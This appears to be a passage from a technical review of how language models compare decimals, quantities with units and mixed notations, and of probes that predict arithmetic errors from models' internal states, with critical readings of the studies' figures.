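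Tokenisation makes models likely to read the digits after a decimal point as a whole number. Llama 3 has tokens of up to three digits, so it can receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11". *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 one of the most pervasive numerical failures and attributes it to a comparison of the final tokens, "11" and "9". If this is right, a model should fail when the whole parts match and the smaller number's decimal digits form the larger whole number. It should correctly compare 9.11 with 9.90, because 90 is larger than 11, and 9.05 with 9.9, if it reads "05" as 5.

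*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) includes a small test of these locations. Sandoval asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to compare five pairs of numbers in two prompt formats. The table shows the results for the format that often led to errors, along with the ratio of the larger number to the smaller.

| Pair | Ratio | Whole-number reading | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 1.076 | wrong | wrong |
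| 8.7 and 8.12 | 1.071 | wrong | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 1.006 | wrong | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 1.046 | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 1.078 | wrong | wrong |

The whole-number reading predicts failures on all five pairs, but Llama fails on only two, a precision of 40%. A size code does even worse. It makes 7.85 and 7.9 the hardest pair, but Llama fails on the two pairs whose numbers are furthest apart. Both failures involve a number ending in .11. People write software versions and some dates in this form, and version 9.11 does come after 9.8, but this explanation would also predict a failure on 8.12 and 8.7. None of the three explanations fits the five pairs, though five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

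The failure on 9.8 and 9.11 also depended on the prompt. Llama gave the wrong answer in a question-and-answer format and the right one in a plainer format. Sandoval corrected the wrong answer by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failed one. Copying at other layers didn't correct it, and copying at layer 10 didn't correct the comparison of 10.9 and 10.11.

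Sandoval's study calls for caution for several reasons. He claims that the repair works on 80% of the pairs, but his results show the error on two pairs and a repair on one. In the main text he describes the question-and-answer format as the one that fails, but in the appendix he lists it as the one that succeeds. He reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but he ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so the trials largely repeat a single observation. He also concludes that the even-numbered heads in layer 10 handle comparison and the odd-numbered ones don't. A head's number is only a label in this architecture, so such a clean split would be surprising and needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

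Sandoval's figures for other models are another reason to doubt that tokenisation explains the errors. He gives error rates of 80% to 85% for two small base Gemma models, which read one digit at a time. These models never have to compare "11" with "9" as tokens, so something else must cause their errors. Mistral 7B also reads single digits, but its error rate was much lower, at 20% to 25%. Sandoval says he ran each model ten times, though, and ten runs can't produce rates such as 85% or 25%, so these numbers are rough at best.

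### Mixed notations and units

Models compare two numbers less accurately when the numbers are written in different notations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7×10² or 580?" Given one worked example, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 50% to 70% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 55.1% and Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, scored 70.0%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 94.2%.

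The open models seem to represent the answer internally. A linear probe on their hidden states identified the larger number at least 93.5% of the time in every model. Another probe estimated each number's size, with a typical error of 2.3% in Mistral 7B. The models therefore encode approximate size alongside the digit circles, at least for the simple prompts in this test. On numbers in scientific papers, the typical error rose to about 19%.

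The probes succeed where the models fail, so the errors probably arise when the models turn the comparison into an answer. For example, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always chose the second number, whatever the values, so they failed on almost every pair in which the first was larger. This bias is unrelated to how the models encode numbers. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the models use the information the probes read. Training the seven models on comparison questions raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and adding a penalty for unclear internal comparisons raised it to 94.8%.

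GPT-4.1 made errors at every ratio between the two numbers, but mostly when the numbers were close, as one would expect if it used a size code. Yuchi and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-4.1 to check whether it does. They also report that models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Levy and Geva found error rates of 3% to 8% for Llama 3 8B on such pairs, but they used a different prompt and chose numbers that differed in only one digit.

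Measurement units give the clearest link between a mechanism and particular pairs. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from 2025, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If $r$ is the number and $s$ the size of the unit, the sign of the following margin gives the right answer:

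$$M=\log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2}+\log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first term is 1.96 and the second is −2, so $M$ is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. In all the models, accuracy was high when $M$ was far from zero and fell sharply near zero.

A model that calculated $M$ with some noise would show this pattern, and so would one that combined only two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. The two-cue model would give the same answer for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because in both cases the number favours the first quantity and the unit favours the second. One of those answers would be wrong, since 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer.

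Sasaki and colleagues tested such explanations by fitting simple formulas to how strongly a model prefers one quantity over the other. They fitted each formula on 20,000 pairs and scored it on 5,000 others. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences each formula explained for metric lengths, where 1 means all of it. The last column covers only pairs in which the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

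| Formula based on | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The margin $M$ | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| A broad set of cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Accuracy falls when the two quantities are nearly equal, and predicting errors there requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Within that region, the margin between the quantities explains almost nothing, but the two cues help predict which way the model will lean. Some of the cues' advantage could come from easy cases. If the nearly equal pairs include some with the same unit, such as 50 cm and 60 cm, the number cue gives the right answer.

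Of the comparison studies, this one comes closest to predicting error location (grade c), because the formulas use only the numbers and units, and Sasaki and colleagues scored them on new pairs. The score measures preferences rather than errors. To forecast errors, a researcher would mark each new pair where the formula favors the smaller quantity, then count how many of those pairs the model gets wrong. Sasaki and colleagues also changed the parts of the models' internal states that correspond to the two cues, and the answers shifted in the expected direction, so the cues have some causal role.

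## Detecting errors from a model's internal state

The lookahead rule and the cues for comparing lengths predict errors from the numbers in the question. Researchers can also train a probe, called an error detector, to predict from the model's internal state, before it writes an answer, whether that answer will be wrong. An error detector can be accurate without explaining why the model fails, and it requires running the model on every problem it checks.

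### Two digits in one state

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, built error detectors for Google's instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Gemma writes one digit per token, so they read its internal state at the "=" sign, just before it writes the hundreds digit. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (1.04%), and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those.

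Sun and colleagues selected 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and used 560 for training and 240 for testing. They trained some probes to read the digit that Gemma was about to write and others to read the correct digit. One type assumes that digits lie on a circle:

$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}(w_1\cdot h,\ w_2\cdot h),\qquad \hat y=\frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

Here $h$ is the state, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are directions the probe learns, and $\theta$ is the resulting angle, so 144° means the digit 4. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed. The circular probe, logistic regression and a small MLP all reached about 92% accuracy for Gemma's own digit in the last layers and over 90% for the correct digit.

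The result for the correct digit is surprising. Even if the probe was right on every sum that Gemma solved, its 90% overall accuracy means it was also right on about 80% of the sums that Gemma got wrong. To test whether the probe had learned to add the operands itself, Sun and colleagues checked layer 5. Probes there could read every digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but not the correct answer. They conclude that the later layers hold partial, noisy information about the right answer, which a probe can refine and the model sometimes fails to use.

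They then built five error detectors. Three use separate probes for Gemma's digit and the correct digit, and flag an error when the probes disagree. They differ only in probe type (circular, logistic or MLP). The fourth uses two circular probes trained together and converts the angle between them into a probability. The fifth is a single MLP that predicts whether the answer will be right without reading any digit.

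Most of the detectors were over 90% accurate in the later layers, and the best reached 95.4%, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. Results were similar for subtraction mixed with addition, and for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The 95.4% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many layers and detectors on a small test set. Still, a probe trained on the model's internal state evidently detects errors much better than the heuristic neurons' support for the right answer, which barely separated solved from failed problems in Llama 3 8B.

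Because Gemma's errors are rare, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would have a precision of only 17% on all 319,972 sums.

### From plain sums to worked solutions

A probe that detects errors would be more useful inside a longer solution than on a standalone sum like 327+471, which a calculator can check. Sun and colleagues therefore put new three-digit numbers into addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They asked Gemma to write each step as an equation and collected 685 steps, again roughly balanced between right and wrong.

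Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate in the later layers. Detectors trained only on plain sums did nearly as well, at about 85%, which suggests that Gemma encodes the numbers similarly in both settings. When Gemma wrote its reasoning freely instead of in equations, the accuracy of the best detector trained on plain sums fell to 72%.

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair the errors. When a detector flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo it. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The best messages fixed only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

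The same method failed when Wen and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers. It fixed 0.08% of the wrong digits, and accuracy per digit fell from 86.3% to 79.9%. They suggest that the states the model computed for the wrong step still influence it when it tries again.

### The right result at some layer

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) started from the number code instead of the errors. The researchers compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest wave frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number at which all the models agreed, but the models agreed much less on other tokens. As the frequency counts in *Convergent Evolution* show, shared waves alone don't mean the models calculate in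 the same way.

Štefánik and colleagues then built a probe in the form of this code. It gives each number $n$ from 0 to 999 the score

$$S(n)=\sum_j a_j\,\sin(\phi_j+f_j n)\,(Wh)_j$$

and picks the highest. The matrix $W$ reads from the state $h$ how strongly each wave is present, and the probe also learns each wave's frequency $f_j$, shift $\phi_j$ and size $a_j$. This is the toy calculation for 108 with the waves fitted to a real model. Tested on numbers left out of training, the probe recovered the number in the text over 90% of the time in most layers and models.

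In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on numbers in ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to text. That may help explain why Sun and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy when Gemma reasoned freely.

The same kind of probe can look for the result of a calculation before the model gives its answer. Štefánik and colleagues trained one for each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and counted how often at least one layer held the correct result.

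| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers with the right result at some layer | Right answers with the right result at no layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | no errors | 1.4% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

They take this as evidence that models often reach a correct result internally that does not appear in the answer. The percentages are less clear than they look, partly because the subtraction figure describes only about two errors per 1,000 problems. Counting a success when a probe reads the correct result at any layer is also generous, because the readings tend to move towards the model's answer gradually. If the readings for 226−68 went 140, 158, 168 and the model answered 168, the problem would count as a success, though the model may only have passed through the correct result,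 158, on the way to 168.

These figures also aren't detection rates, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which layer is right. A practical detector could flag an answer when it matches no layer's answer. In every 1,000 multiplication problems, that would flag at least 236 of the 904 correct answers (26.1%). Even if it also caught all 96 errors, at most 29% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

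The division failures probably have a cause other than bad calculation, since the model holds the right quotient in 94.4% of them. Perhaps the prompt leads it to begin its answer in an unexpected form, but Štefánik and colleagues don't report what it wrote.

Their first repair also fits this reading. They deleted one layer at a time, choosing layers after which a correct result often disappeared. In division, all three deletions helped, removing 27% to 64% of the errors. If 64% refers to all the division errors, deleting one layer raised accuracy from 5.9% to about 66%. A deletion is unlikely to have taught the model to divide. In multiplication, only one of the three deletions helped, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%.

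The second repair pushed the model's state $h$ towards the right answer $y$ by replacing it with the mixture $\alpha h+(1-\alpha)e_y$, where $e_y$ is a state constructed so that the probe reads it as $y$. In the best cases, this corrected 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors across three models. The repair isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing that the model is wrong and what the right answer is. The corrections are evidence that later layers make some use of the wave code that the probe reads, but most errors remained even with the right answer supplied.

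### Checking whether the mechanism ran

Sun and colleagues' detectors learn from examples of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues instead asked whether a model is using the mechanism that normally produces its right answers. They tested five tasks, mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Only one was built around numbers, the price-range question from the Alpaca study, in which the model checks a price against a lower and an upper bound.

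They call their main method counterfactual simulation. For the lower bound, it works as follows:

1. Find the part of the state that encodes whether the price is above the lower bound, using questions the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new question. Suppose it answers yes, which implies that the price is above the bound.
3. Copy that part of the state into several known questions where the price is too low and the right answer is therefore no.
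4. Count how often the answer changes to yes, as it should if the copied part really encodes "above the bound".

They do the same for the upper bound. A low count suggests that the model didn't reach its answer through the usual checks, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

Their other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a classifier on the part of the state that encodes a check, then scores each new question by the classifier's certainty. The score is low if the state lies between "above the bound" and "below the bound".

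Huang and colleagues then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with another currency symbol. The table shows AUC-ROC scores (0.5 is chance) on the price question.

| Method | Usual prompt | Different currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's first output tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe at the last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
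| Correctness probe on the two checks | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On the usual prompt, an ordinary probe beat the methods that rely on the mechanism. With the new symbol, that probe did little better than chance, while counterfactual simulation's score fell by only 0.051. Across all five tasks, simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, and it did best in eight of the ten tests with altered inputs. On the price question with typing errors, value probing scored 0.870, compared with 0.777 for the model's output probabilities.

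This is the best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps to detect errors, but it doesn't cover numbers outside the tested range, because the prices stayed between 0 and 20 and only the wording and symbols changed. The method also requires several extra runs per question, and it works only if someone has already found the mechanism. GPT-J's operand helix would be a poor choice for such a check, because the model could represent both operands correctly and still add them wrongly. Huang and colleagues saw this problem in their own results, where some parts of the state in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to fail.

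### What the operands give away

A detector can flag errors only in sums the model has been run on. This hardly matters for three-digit addition, where Sun and colleagues ran the model on nearly every sum in their range. But there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose three ten-digit numbers, too many to run the model on. The lookahead rule marks risky sums of any length without running the model.

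However, the rule could account for at most about half of GPT-J's errors, whereas a detector can learn to recognise any error that leaves a trace in the model's internal state. The rule may do much better on the Gemma 2 model that Sun and colleagues studied. That model writes its answers one digit at a time, and its errors are almost always in the hundreds digit, as the rule predicts. About 32,000 of its sums have tens digits that add up to nine. If all 3,329 errors were among them, flagging those sums would catch every error and wrongly flag 9% of the correct answers. The rule would then score 95% on a balanced test, the same as the best detectors. If only 90% of the errors were among them, it would still score about 90%.

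Sun and colleagues don't report which operand pairs failed, so the true figure is unknown. Their detectors may therefore have learned mainly to recognise columns that add up to nine, which the model must compute in its later layers. A fairer test would use only sums whose tens digits add up to nine, half of them solved and half failed. The lookahead rule can't distinguish the solved sums from the failed ones, so a detector that still scored well would be using information that the rule misses.

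Wen and colleagues' noisy estimate of the carry can also be turned into a prediction from the operands. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the carry potential and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of a carry error in a column is

$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve exceeds $z$. For Qwen3-4B, $\sigma$ was about 0.05. A column whose potential is 0.02 from a whole number then fails 34% of the time, one that is 0.10 away fails 2% of the time, and one halfway between whole numbers almost never fails. The curve explained 80% of the variation in error rates between groups of columns with similar potentials, though Wen and colleagues fitted and scored it on the same sums. With four numbers to add, the noise rose to 0.12, and with five to 0.25.

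A detector adds little if it can't beat this formula, which is based on the operands. If the formula held exactly, flagging every column within 0.08 of a whole number would catch about 94% of the errors and wrongly flag about 13% of the correct digits, for a score of about 90% on balanced data. The real score would be somewhat lower, because the fit is imperfect and about 7% of the errors weren't off by one. Wen and colleagues' correctness probe, which reads the model's final state, scored 82.4%, also on balanced data, but they don't compare it with the formula.

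The model's internal state should still contain information that the operands don't. Under the noisy account, two columns with the same potential are equally likely to fail, and only the noise in a particular run determines which one does. A probe that could read the noisy estimate would show which side of the threshold it fell on.

### Whether a detector needs the mechanism

Much of the detectors' success doesn't seem to depend on knowing how a model adds. For their repairs, Sun and colleagues used the single MLP, which they describe as the best-performing option, rather than the circular probes inspired by research on number codes. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC-ROC of 0.955 for logistic regression on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to math problems, compared with 0.944 for a small MLP. Training on 20 problems was enough, and the paper describes the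 signal in its subtitle as "diagnostic, not causal".

Some of that success may not require the internal state either. Sun and colleagues compare their detectors only with a constant guess, not with the probability that Gemma assigns to its own answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) make a stronger comparison on other kinds of task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first combined the information available from a model's output into one detector. Adding hidden states then raised its AUC-ROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

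A model's internal state may be more useful for detecting errors before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model on logic questions and read its state 48 tokens into its reasoning. Where the model hadn't yet stated an answer, a probe on the state scored 0.758, and one on surface features of the text scored 0.515. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the same text did better than the probe on the state, so the text already contained information that the surface features missed.

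Wen and colleagues' repair method, which uses knowledge of the carrying mechanism, did about as well as a plain probe for the correct digit. The method decodes the column's digit sum and the carry potential from the model's internal state, and overrides the model's digit if it fits neither the sum nor any plausible carry. This fixed 30.5% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. The plain probe fixed 31.7% and reached 89.1%.

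The mechanism was more useful for locating the fault. When Wen and colleagues kept the decoded digit sum but supplied the true carry, accuracy rose to 96.0%. When they kept the decoded carry but supplied the true digit sum, it reached only 90.5%. So the carry estimate is the weaker part in Qwen3-4B. A detector that returns only "right" or "wrong" could not have shown this.
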